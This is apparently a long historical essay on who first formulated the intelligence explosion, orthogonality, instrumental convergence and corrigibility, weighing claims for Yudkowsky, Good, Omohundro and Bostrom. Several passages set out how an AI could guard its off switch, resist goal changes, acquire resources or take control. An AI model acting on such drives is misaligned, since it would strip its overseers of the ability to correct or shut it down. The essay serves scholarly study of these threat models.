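# Who first formulated the core ideas of AI risk: Eliezer Yudkowsky and the competing claims

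## The four ideas, the people, and what it means to be first

AI risk researchers study whether artificial intelligence more capable than people could cause catastrophes, including human extinction, and how to prevent them. Many of the field's best-known arguments rest on four ideas: the intelligence explosion, the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and corrigibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, has said that he invented much of the field, and both admirers and critics often credit him with its central ideas. Others credit the statistician I. J. Good, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro or the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

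### The four ideas

An intelligence explosion would begin with a machine better than humans at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could design a better one again, and machine intelligence would quickly surpass human intelligence. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, quotes Good's 1965 definition, which rests on the observation that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities also surpasses them at designing machines. Suppose the first such machine needs a year to design its successor, and each generation works twice as fast as the last. The waits are then 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on, and their sum never exceeds two years, however many generations follow. The explosion depends on something like this pattern. If each improvement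 is harder to find than the one before, the waits may stay level or lengthen, and progress continues without an explosion.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent, however intelligent or unintelligent, could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. An AI with the skill of the best engineers alive could use that skill to cure malaria or to count the blades of grass in a park. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not wisdom or kindness. Burden et al. explain that he was arguing against the assumption that a more intelligent system would naturally arrive at better goals. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals real systems are likely to have.

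Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. The malaria machine and the grass-counting machine have different goals, yet both would do better with more computers, more money and nobody switching them off. Philosophers call these intermediate goals instrumental because an agent pursues them only as a means to something else. Omohundro called a similar set of tendencies "basic AI drives", and held that advanced systems will have them unless designers explicitly counteract them. He listed self-preservation, self-improvement, rational behavior, resistance to any change of goal, and acquiring resources.

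Designers would like an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it or shut it down. If the engineers find that the grass-counting machine has been counting weeds and go to switch it off for repairs, a corrigible machine lets them, without hiding the error or disabling the switch. Designers can't easily get this behavior by attaching a value to being switched off. If the machine values carrying on at 10 and shutdown at 2, it has a reason to guard the switch. If it values shutdown at 20, it has a reason to alarm the engineers until they press it. Burden et al. describe this problem, which they take from a paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, and add that making the machine indifferent between the two outcomes causes other problems.

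Together, the four ideas make roughly this argument. People may build a machine that can improve itself, or design its successors, faster than anyone can supervise. Its intelligence doesn't guarantee that its goals are good (orthogonality), and nobody yet knows how to specify good goals reliably, a premise the argument needs but none of the four ideas supplies. Even a harmless-looking goal gives the machine reasons to gather resources and keep itself running (instrumental convergence). For the same reasons, it would have grounds to stop anyone from correcting its goals, so someone has to build in corrigibility.

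Each step is open to dispute. The argument also assumes that AI systems are agents that maximize expected utility, meaning they choose whichever action has the highest value on average, weighted by probability. Burden et al. point out that human beings do not obviously behave that way, so general intelligence does not seem to require it. A writer can hold one of the ideas without the others, for example by predicting an intelligence explosion without considering orthogonality, or by worrying about the off switch while expecting slow progress. A claim to have originated "AI risk" is therefore at least four claims, and the same person need not have been first to all four ideas.

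### The people

I. J. Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and taught at Virginia Tech from 1967. *History of AI Risk Thought* (pedrochaves et al.), a short wiki article, credits him with coining "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His 1993 essay popularized the word "singularity" for a point at which technological change becomes too fast to comprehend. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word that way in the 1950s.

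Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is self-taught and has spent his career outside universities. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first planned to build a safe advanced AI itself, and only later turned to the safety problems that advanced AI would pose no matter who built it. Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI" in about 2000 for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them. Steve Omohundro (born 1959) trained as a physicist at Berkeley, taught computer science at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, and later founded a company, Self-Aware Systems. He set out the basic AI drives in 2007 and 2008.

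Nick Bostrom (born 1973), a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected most of the arguments. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician, worked at the same institute from about 2010, partly on ways to make an AI indifferent to being switched off.

This community was small. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part in the Extropians, an email list started in 1991 for enthusiasts of radical technology, and Yudkowsky founded another list, SL4, in 2000.

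### Several kinds of credit

A much older dispute shows how many different things "first" can mean. On 1 July 1858 members of the Linnean Society of London heard two accounts of evolution by natural selection, one by Charles Darwin and one by Alfred Russel Wallace. Darwin had an unpublished essay on the subject from 1844, and Wallace had reached the idea independently while collecting specimens in Southeast Asia. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in November 1859. In April 1860 Matthew, a Scottish landowner and fruit farmer, claimed the discovery in a letter to a gardening newspaper. The letter, *Nature's law of selection*, cited a book on naval timber that he had published in 1831. Darwin conceded at once, in *To Gardeners' Chronicle*, that Matthew "has anticipated by many years" his own explanation. He added that it was no surprise that neither he nor, apparently, any other naturalist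 had heard of Matthew's views, since they were brief and appeared in the appendix to a book on that subject.

Darwin, Wallace and Matthew all have a good claim, though to different things.

| Kind of credit | What earns it | In the case of natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | Putting the idea into words that others could read | Matthew in 1831, with partial forerunners |
| First argument | Giving reasons that could persuade a doubter | Matthew in brief; Darwin and Wallace at length |
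| First formal treatment | Stating it precisely enough to prove or calculate something | Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright, from about 1918 to 1932 |
| First use of the name | Supplying the term that stuck | Darwin |
| Making it widely known | Getting other people to take it up | Darwin, from 1859 |

A good name matters because it lets people look up, cite and argue about an idea. It also tends to draw credit away from whoever had the idea earlier. The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca complained for more than thirty-five years that Vilfredo Pareto had taken his theory of "the political class" and renamed it with the far more popular word "elite". Merton (1963) gives this example in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, which describes many such quarrels.

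Robert K. Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, studied what he called multiples, which are discoveries that two or more people make independently, at the same time or years apart. Earlier scholars had compiled lists of them, one with about 150 cases. Merton argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. He noted that people had been rediscovering this hypothesis for centuries. In a 1961 paper, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so a discovery made only once is what needs a special explanation. This stronger claim is hard to refute, because one can always suppose that someone else would have made the discovery later.

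Merton still thought individuals mattered. A published idea may go unnoticed until someone finds it again, as happened to Matthew's, and then the later discoverer is the one who changes what other people think. Merton also thought the wish for recognition was a normal product of an institution that prizes originality, and he did not treat priority disputes as a mark of bad character. He and his colleague Elinor Barber closely examined 264 multiples. Of the 36 from before 1700, 92% had led to strenuous fights over priority, compared with 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. He called this result preliminary and suggested that scientists may have grown used to the likelihood that others are working on the same thing.

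### What counts as evidence

The best evidence of who had an idea, and when, is a dated public text, because anyone can check whether the idea is in it. Citations and acknowledgments come next, because they record what an author had read, or at least was willing to credit. Testimony from contemporaries ranks third, and the claimant's own recollection ranks last. Contemporaries were present, but friendships, rivalries and faulty memories can distort their accounts.

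That low rank reflects fallible memory more than dishonesty. Merton describes cryptomnesia, in which a person forgets having met an idea, sometimes even their own, and later takes it for a new one. The pharmacologist Otto Loewi woke in the night with an idea for an experiment that proved the chemical transmission of nerve impulses. Years later he told the story to a congress of physiologists, and a former student reminded him that he had fully reported the basic idea eighteen years before that night, which Loewi had entirely forgotten. People's memory of their own role also shifts with circumstances. In 1909 Sigmund Freud told an American audience that the merit of creating psychoanalysis belonged to his older colleague Josef Breuer. Five years later he had decided that he must be the true originator of whatever was distinctive in it.

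A dated text shows that its author had an idea by that date, but he may have had it years earlier. For AI risk the gap could be large, since much of the early discussion took place by email. Muehlhauser (2012), who ran the Singularity Institute at the time, wrote in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that important new ideas had appeared on the Extropians list, which Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. He added that the subscribers had agreed to keep the list's early years private, and he put the end of the private period at 1998. A reader then found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the list's archive. The evidence for the first half of the 1990s is still mostly people's recollections.

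It is also easy to read an idea into an old text when one already knows how the idea later developed. The historian Quentin Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, objected to the habit of praising past writers for their "anticipations" of later doctrines. His example is the medieval writer Marsilius of Padua, whom scholars debated as a possible founder of the separation of powers, although the terms of that debate did not exist until about two centuries after his death. Skinner's objection applies to AI risk too. Muehlhauser's timeline lists "convergent instrumental goals" under a 1977 novel, *The Adolescence of P-1*, in which a computer program learns to protect itself and acquire resources. The plot does contain that behavior, but it concerns a single machine, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about nearly all machines.

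An earlier date does not show influence, and Matthew's book is an example. A modern critic, Mike Sutton, has argued that Matthew's idea must have reached Darwin and Wallace through naturalists who knew the book. The Wallace Fund's *Did Patrick Matthew independently discover natural selection?* (2016) replies that no known letters support this, that the supposed go-betweens never discussed natural selection in print, and that Wallace had met none of them before 1858. Darwin's statement that he had not known the book is only a claimant's memory, but it is believable because there is no trace of contact and there is a well-documented route by which he could have reached the idea on his own.

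In *Verbal Behavior* (1957; B. F. Skinner Foundation edition, 2025), the psychologist B. F. Skinner set a useful test for borrowing. Besides finding a similar passage that the later author could have read, one must show that "the behavior is not probable for other reasons". This is hard to show for ideas about AI. By the 2000s many researchers modeled AI systems as agents that maximize expected value, and anyone who took that model seriously and asked what such an agent would do about its off switch might quickly conclude on their own that it would try to preserve itself.

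A missing citation, however, does not show independence. *Problems of citation analysis* (MacRoberts and MacRoberts, 2010) examined articles in biogeography and found that most of the influence on them went uncited. Other fields may differ, but there is no reason to expect better of email lists and blog posts, where nobody demanded references. Independence also has degrees. Darwin and Wallace did not take natural selection from each other, but both had read Thomas Malthus on population and said he had set them thinking. Two writers on AI who had both read Good, or had both learned the same decision theory, could likewise have reached an idea separately from a shared source. Claiming a closer connection between a particular pair requires evidence of contact, such as a reply in an archived thread or a name in the acknowledgments.

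## Three views of who originated the ideas

The case for Yudkowsky as the main originator begins with two statements he made, one in 2021 and one in 2022. They claim different things but are easy to confuse.

### Yudkowsky's own account

In a 2021 online discussion, another researcher wrote that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had coined the word "corrigibility". Yudkowsky replied that he remembered coining it himself, but warned that his memory of his own life was unreliable. Miles had in fact proposed the word. Yudkowsky added that he seldom corrects people who credit his ideas to others. He wrote that it would look bad if people traced every concept he really had invented back to him, because the truth about his share of the field "does not look good for the field or for humanity's prospects".

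Yudkowsky is claiming to have been first. He uses the word "invent", but doesn't say how many concepts he invented, which ones, or when. Even a reader who accepts the claim can't tell whether it covers orthogonality, for example, or the intelligence explosion, which Good had described in print before Yudkowsky was born. Yudkowsky presents his priority as bad news, because he thinks that many people would have come up with the basic concepts in a healthy field, and that in this one they didn't.

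The 2022 statement comes from *AGI Ruin*, his list of 43 reasons he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's) to kill everyone. Item 39 begins, "I figured this stuff out using the null string as input". In programming, a null string is text with no characters, so he means that he started from nothing. He goes on to say he has little hope of getting real work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) from anyone who had to wait for someone else to persuade them. He also says he doesn't understand the ability to notice deadly problems unprompted and doesn't know how to teach it.

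"This stuff" most naturally refers to the dangers on the list, and two of the four ideas aren't among them. Before the first item, Yudkowsky says he assumes readers already know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are and why they are true, but he doesn't say there who thought of them. In item 39, he is therefore claiming that nobody had to persuade him of the dangers. This implies that he noticed them independently, but not that he noticed them first.

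Items 41 to 43 come closer to a claim of priority. Yudkowsky writes there that being able to write such a list from scratch is the mark of a core alignment researcher. He says that apparently nobody had done so before him, and that after his twenty-one years of work on the problem, humanity still had only one person who could. He allows that others may have known all of it and been unable to write it up clearly, but he doubts it. One reader suggested that people such as Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, both well-known alignment researchers, could have written the list but thought they had better things to do. Whichever explanation is right, the lack of a rival list in 2022 is weak evidence about who first had the ideas ten or twenty years earlier.

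A better argument for Yudkowsky than his own memory came from another reader of the list. This reader granted that earlier figures, including the novelist George Eliot in 1879 and Alan Turing in 1951, had foreseen machines superseding people. But the reader wrote that they were speculating about where the universe was heading, and that trying to make a plan was a bolder step. On this account, Yudkowsky was original in treating a machine takeover of the world as a problem that someone could solve.

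### "The founder" and "a founding researcher"

Most descriptions of Yudkowsky by other people use some form of the word "founder". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that if anyone creates a superintelligence with methods like today's, every human being will die. The book's website calls Yudkowsky "a founding researcher of the field of AI alignment", and MIRI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page uses the same phrase. The *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page of Hachette Book Group, the American publisher, describes him as one of several founding researchers.

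Penguin, the British publisher of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes Yudkowsky differently on two pages about the book. On the page with the subtitle "The Threat to Humanity of Superintelligent AI", apparently the earlier of the two, it calls him "the founder" of alignment research. On the other, it calls him "a founding researcher" who "sparked early scientific research on the problem". TIME, on the page about him that accompanies his articles for the magazine, says that he has worked on aligning AGI since 2001 and is "widely regarded as a founder of the field".

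Most of this is publicity, which tends to exaggerate an author's importance. The same claim is stronger evidence when it comes from a critic. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says it expected a clear explanation of the danger because Yudkowsky was "the founder of AI safety". It finds the book disappointing but does not retract that description.

News coverage gave Yudkowsky less credit, or perhaps reporters were just less interested in the question. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, published on the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2025) introduced Yudkowsky and Soares simply as AI researchers. The review in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, placed their book in a long line of works on catastrophic AI risk. The first it names is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), followed by later books by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer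 scientist Stuart Russell. These are all books, however, and Yudkowsky's early writing was mostly in emails, blog posts and online essays.

Calling someone a founder also doesn't establish who originated the ideas. Someone could have founded the field by starting an institution, raising money and persuading others that the problem is real, using only ideas from Good and Vinge. The descriptions are decent evidence that Yudkowsky got people to work on AI risk, which even his critics concede, but none includes the claim that he was first to any of the four ideas.

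### Many people over many decades

Luke Muehlhauser was running Yudkowsky's institute when he compiled his timeline of early ideas about AI risk, so he had no obvious motive to understate Yudkowsky's contribution. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he concluded that the ideas had changed gradually and led to new ones as one person after another took them up, rather than springing from "a Few Great Men". When a reader asked whether this sort of scholarship was worth his time, Muehlhauser answered that the history might reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people judge how often others reach such conclusions on their own.

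His timeline starts in 1863, when the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and recommended destroying all of them. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of human life and lobotomize anyone who resists. Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1966 an author named Cade argued that rival nations would feel forced to hand political decisions to intelligent machines, and that a single machine authority would eventually dominate the Earth. The roboticist Hans Moravec agreed in 1988 that such machines threatened human existence, but thought people should build them anyway, as protection against asteroids and deadly viruses.

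In 1970 Good proposed an association to study the consequences of machines more intelligent than people, and hoped for a thorough discussion of the necessary safeguards by 1980. This counts against the argument that Yudkowsky was the first to treat machine takeover as a problem to solve, though it was Yudkowsky who founded an institute to work on it.

The timeline is strong evidence that much of the worry was in print by 1993, when Yudkowsky turned fourteen. It can't show what he added, because it stops there, and Muehlhauser himself wrote that new ideas came much faster after 1993, as interest grew. The timeline also covers the four ideas unevenly. It has a clear entry for the intelligence explosion, only the plot of a novel for instrumental convergence, and no entry for orthogonality. Williamson's machines come closest to orthogonality, but they illustrate how badly a simple rule captures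 what people value, which is a different point from whether high intelligence can go with any goal.

The dates also don't establish Muehlhauser's conclusion that the ideas passed from person to person. A chronological list of similar ideas would look the same if each writer had reached them independently, as Merton would lead one to expect. Muehlhauser does add pointers from many old entries to later authors, including Yudkowsky, but these mark a resemblance and don't show that the later author had read the earlier one.

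Burden et al. continue the history past 1993 but discuss fewer people. They describe nearly everything before 2000 as speculation, and quote Turing's admission that he had no very convincing arguments for his views. They say that during the 2000s people began to reason about advanced AI using probability and decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. They see Yudkowsky's writing for the Singularity Institute as marking this change, and most of their account of the period is about him and Bostrom.

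Yet they spread the credit for individual ideas widely. They credit Good with the intelligence explosion, Omohundro with the AI drives, and Bostrom with orthogonality and with instrumental convergence, which they treat as an elaboration of Omohundro. For corrigibility they cite a paper by Soares and colleagues, including Yudkowsky. They credit Yudkowsky alone with Friendly AI and "coherent extrapolated volition", his proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. In this history, Yudkowsky changed how people reasoned about the problem, but his only claim to any of the four ideas is as a co-author of the corrigibility paper.

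### Omohundro, Bostrom and the academic formulations

Other writers credit whoever stated the ideas in a form that scholars could use. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, gave this view its label with the term "Omohundro–Bostrom theory". In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) describes the theory's two cornerstones as the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. The orthogonality thesis is that you can infer almost nothing about a machine's final goal from its intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis is that you can still predict much of what the machine will do.

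*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) credits Omohundro with first developing instrumental convergence, in 2008. The paper calls it the "pretty much only game in town". Häggström thought it was the only framework available for predicting what an advanced AI would want, but that its foundations needed more work.

Most of these scholars cite Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which argues briefly for two theses and states one of them, orthogonality, in a single sentence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) attributes the orthogonality thesis to Bostrom and mentions David Hume's related argument of 1738 that reason serves the passions. It attributes the idea of convergent goals to both Omohundro and Bostrom.

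Scholars were still assigning credit this way in 2026. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites Omohundro's 2008 paper and Bostrom's 2012 paper for the idea that agents of many kinds would seek power. It argues that none of the leading defenses establishes instrumental convergence in a form strong enough to support the usual argument for existential risk. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites Bostrom for orthogonality and for the famous example of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips, though the origin of that example is also disputed. It argues that intelligence and values are not separable in the way the orthogonality thesis requires.

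Even Yudkowsky's colleagues have followed the same practice. Bensinger (2015), in *From the MIRI Blog*, announced a MIRI associate's new mathematical work on convergent goals. He introduced the idea as something Omohundro had argued for and Bostrom had named.

The best reason to credit a careful formulation is that people can find its flaws. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström split orthogonality into a strong version, in which almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal in every environment, and a weak version, in which each such pairing is possible in at least one environment.

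*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) shows why this matters with a story about an AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. A more powerful AI, which can read its code, orders it to adopt a new goal of preserving ecosystems. If it obeys, the more powerful AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the more powerful AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. Obeying produces more paperclips, so the first AI rewrites its own goal. In that environment, a highly intelligent AI would not keep the goal of maximizing paperclips for long. Cases like this count against the strong version but not the weak one. It would be hard to draw that distinction from a passing remark that clever machines might have strange goals.

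However, Häggström's label is narrower than it sounds. The same 2021 paper discusses an argument that two critics, Müller and Cannon, had laid out in steps in order to attack it. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is in effect the orthogonality thesis, and the conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Häggström traces the first premise to Turing in 1951. He says that Bostrom was the first to formalize the second, in 2012, but that it appears more implicitly in a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky, "along with the argument as a whole".

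Häggström, who coined the term "Omohundro–Bostrom theory", finds the complete argument in Yudkowsky's writing from four years before Bostrom's paper. The term refers to a theory of AI goals built from two of the four ideas, and Häggström didn't intend it as a history of the subject.

The citations also need to be interpreted with care, because a scholar who cites Bostrom (2012) is mostly telling readers where to find a clear definition in a journal. An email or web essay from 2001 serves that purpose badly. Academic authors would probably cite Bostrom and Omohundro even if someone had said the same thing earlier on a mailing list, and few had any reason to check.

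### Goertzel's comparison of Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had known Yudkowsky since the early days of the Singularity Institute, read the history differently. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review article that shares its main title with Bostrom's book, headed one section "Scratch the surface of Bostrom, find Yudkowsky". He treated the two men and their institutes as sharing one set of ideas. These ideas start from the premises that known physics allows superintelligence and that machines able to improve themselves are a very likely route to it. Both men also think of an AI as a system that maximizes a reward. Goertzel considered this only one possible design, and thought they had mistaken its dangers for dangers of AI in general.

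In Goertzel's account, Yudkowsky had the creative ideas and scattered them over some fifteen years of informal writing, and Bostrom gave them detail and rigor in a style that sober academics would take seriously. Goertzel wrote that Yudkowsky really seemed to have already put forward every one of the Big Ideas in Bostrom's book. He admitted that this was not quite fair to Bostrom, who had added many detailed ideas.

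Goertzel compared Bostrom's role to that of the philosopher David Chalmers. In 2010 Chalmers gave a careful version of the argument for a technological singularity, which Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made more casually. Goertzel thought this version added little conceptually, but that its care had some value. Critics had complained that "intelligence" is too vague a word to support the argument. Chalmers showed that the vagueness does no harm as long as some of the important abilities the word covers can keep improving.

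Goertzel's testimony deserves some weight. He knew the people involved, had organized a conference with Bostrom in 2012, and thought that both Bostrom and Yudkowsky exaggerated the danger, so he had no reason to promote their cause. But he claims more in the body of the article, where he says that every Big Idea came from Yudkowsky earlier, than in the abstract, where he says that nearly all the core ideas appeared "previously or concurrently" in Yudkowsky's thinking. "Concurrently" is a large concession in a dispute over priority, because it allows that Yudkowsky may not have had some of them first.

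His choice of texts is also a problem. For Yudkowsky he relies partly on *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a 2015 collection of older blog posts, so the comparison depends on when each post first appeared. For Bostrom he uses a book from 2014, although he mentions that he already knew most of its themes from Bostrom's earlier papers. Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the late 1990s, so Yudkowsky could easily have published his ideas before the book but after the papers.

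The earliest Yudkowsky text that Goertzel quotes, an essay first written in 1996, describes AIs that speed up their own development until humans can no longer predict what will happen. The essay also quotes Vinge on the singularity, so Yudkowsky had outside input for at least the idea of an intelligence explosion.

### Where the views part

Three of these sources disagree less than one might expect. The table lists the people each source connects with an idea, including writers treated only as forerunners.

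| Idea | Muehlhauser | Burden et al. | Häggström |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | John von Neumann, 1948–1949, as a forerunner; Good, 1959 | Good, 1965 | Turing, 1951, for the related premise that machines would escape control |
| Orthogonality | No entry | Bostrom | Yudkowsky, 2008, implicitly; Bostrom, 2012, formally |
| Instrumental convergence | A novel by Thomas J. Ryan, 1977 | Omohundro, then Bostrom | Omohundro, 2008; Bostrom, 2012 |
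| Corrigibility | Good, 1970, on why switching off the power may fail | Soares and colleagues | Outside the theory |

Yudkowsky did not originate the idea of an intelligence explosion on any of the three views, and he doesn't claim to have done so in his 2021 remark. For the other ideas, much depends on what he wrote between about 2000 and 2012, and dated texts can settle part of the disagreement. For example, if he argued in a 2001 document that AIs with very different final goals would all want resources, he was ahead of Omohundro by six or seven years, however many papers cite Omohundro. If he only mentioned the possibility in passing, he has a claim to an early statement of the idea, but Omohundro may still have been the first to argue for it.

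Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the dates. Häggström finds orthogonality "implicitly" in Yudkowsky's 2008 paper and formally in Bostrom's 2012 paper. Whether Bostrom then originated the thesis depends on whether spelling out and naming a premise counts as originating it. Yudkowsky himself said, at least of corrigibility, that inventing the concept and finding the word were separate achievements. People who credit Bostrom with orthogonality are often right about the name and the formal statement, though Yudkowsky may have used the idea earlier.

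The remaining question is whether the later authors drew on Yudkowsky. Goertzel thought that Yudkowsky's ideas had reached a wider public partly through the many contacts between MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. That is plausible, but those contacts don't show which group any particular idea came from, and they aren't evidence about Omohundro. If Omohundro worked out his theory of AI drives without having read Yudkowsky, his contribution is independent even if it came second, as Wallace's was. If he had read Yudkowsky, the originality of his contribution depends largely on what he read and how far he went beyond it. The same test applies to Yudkowsky, because a claim to have started from nothing is a claim about what one had read, which other people can check.

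## The intelligence explosion: Good, Vinge and what Yudkowsky added

The intelligence explosion is the easiest of the four ideas to trace, because Good published it twice and most later writers quote him. It is harder to tell what he left for others to add.

### Good's argument

Good gave the argument in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper mostly about artificial neural networks, memory and meaning. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He left the next step implicit: since people would have designed the first such machine, it could design one better than itself, and its successor could do the same. He concluded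 that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This proviso, which takes up half a sentence, was a forerunner of later research on shutting AI systems down.

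Good's argument is weaker than his word "unquestionably" suggests. He compares the machine with any one person, but large teams design computers, and a machine that is better than any single engineer might still be worse than ten thousand of them working together. He also shows only that a better machine is possible at each step, not that the improvements will stay as large or come as quickly.

Good answered two objections. The first came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of average intelligence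 would be a waste of money, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the price could buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no evidence for this assumption about how much extra intelligence extra money buys, and much of the later debate is about assumptions of that kind.

Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so the paper isn't a warning. He took another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". But he admitted that its value could be negative and that the human race might become redundant.

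Good had already made the main point in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) mainly assesses the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and discusses the explosion only on its last page. Good wrote that once someone has built a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, it can be put to work designing an even better one. At that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur", and people will no longer need to work. He thought this would lead to either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

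In the lecture, Good also said that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so people would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many superb ones. He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a date between 1972 and 1989.

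Good's 1959 lecture describes the explosion, the danger and a remedy, but it asserts without argument that the explosion will happen. His 1965 paper adds the definition and the premise that turn this assertion into an argument that critics can examine piece by piece, and it gives the idea its name. The paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished the first draft in April 1963.

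In his sentence about the explosion, Good cites three earlier works, all his own: a 1951 review of a book by the computing pioneer Douglas Hartree, the 1959 lecture, and a 1962 essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence. He apparently traced the line of thought to his own work from 1951 or before. He cites the three works only as examples, so the citation doesn't show how much of the argument was in the review. If the review contained the feedback loop, Good published the idea eight years before the lecture that historians usually cite.

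### Turing and von Neumann

Turing, Good's wartime colleague, had already predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. These are reasons to expect machines to learn a great deal, but Turing doesn't have them designing their successors, which is the step that makes Good's version an explosion.

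Turing had come close to the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1950, when he compared minds to atomic piles. In most minds, he wrote, an idea produces on average less than one further idea and dies away, but in a few it sets off a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical" too. In his analogy, though, the ideas multiply without changing the machine that has them.

John von Neumann, who did much to establish the design of the modern computer, came at least as close in lectures he gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He was puzzled that a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, which suggests that complexity must decline from maker to product, yet simple organisms have had much more complex descendants. He proposed that there is a critical size, which he guessed to be millions of parts, below which automata can make only things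 simpler than themselves. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes in his timeline, von Neumann said that above this size the process can become "explosive" if properly arranged, with each automaton producing others that are more complex and more capable than itself.

Muehlhauser thought von Neumann's idea was very nearly the intelligence explosion, and it does include the part Turing left out. But von Neumann was asking how anything can build something more complicated than itself. He didn't say machines would overtake human designers or that this would matter to people.

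Good and von Neumann both wrote of a critical size and an explosion. Everyone in their circle knew how a chain reaction worked, and Turing had used the same comparison. This is a simpler explanation for the overlap than Good having taken the idea from von Neumann. Von Neumann's Illinois lectures were published only in 1966, after Good's paper, although his milder remark from 1948, that automata above a certain level could construct "higher entities", was available earlier. Good's debt to Turing is harder to rule out. In 1965 Good was still quoting a private remark about computers that the mathematician Max Newman had made to him in 1946, and Newman was a regular panelist on the programme for which Turing wrote his talk. Good may well have heard these men discuss intelligent machines for years. However, no dated text before Good's own puts the whole argument together.

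### Vinge and the unpredictable future

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) takes his central mechanism from Good and credits him. He quotes Good's paragraph at length, including the condition about docility, and says that Good saw "the essence of the runaway" but stopped short of its worst implications. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be a tool of humankind than people are the tools of rabbits. The criticism that Good stopped short is fair to the paragraph Vinge quoted, but less fair to the 1959 lecture, where Good had mentioned extermination.

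Vinge called this turning point a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working there. He noted that von Neumann had already used the word, in a conversation later paraphrased by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, but thought von Neumann still had ordinary technological progress in mind. Vinge considered the creation of greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity. He thought such intelligence could come from computers, from large networks that "wake up", from very close links between people and machines, or from biology. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

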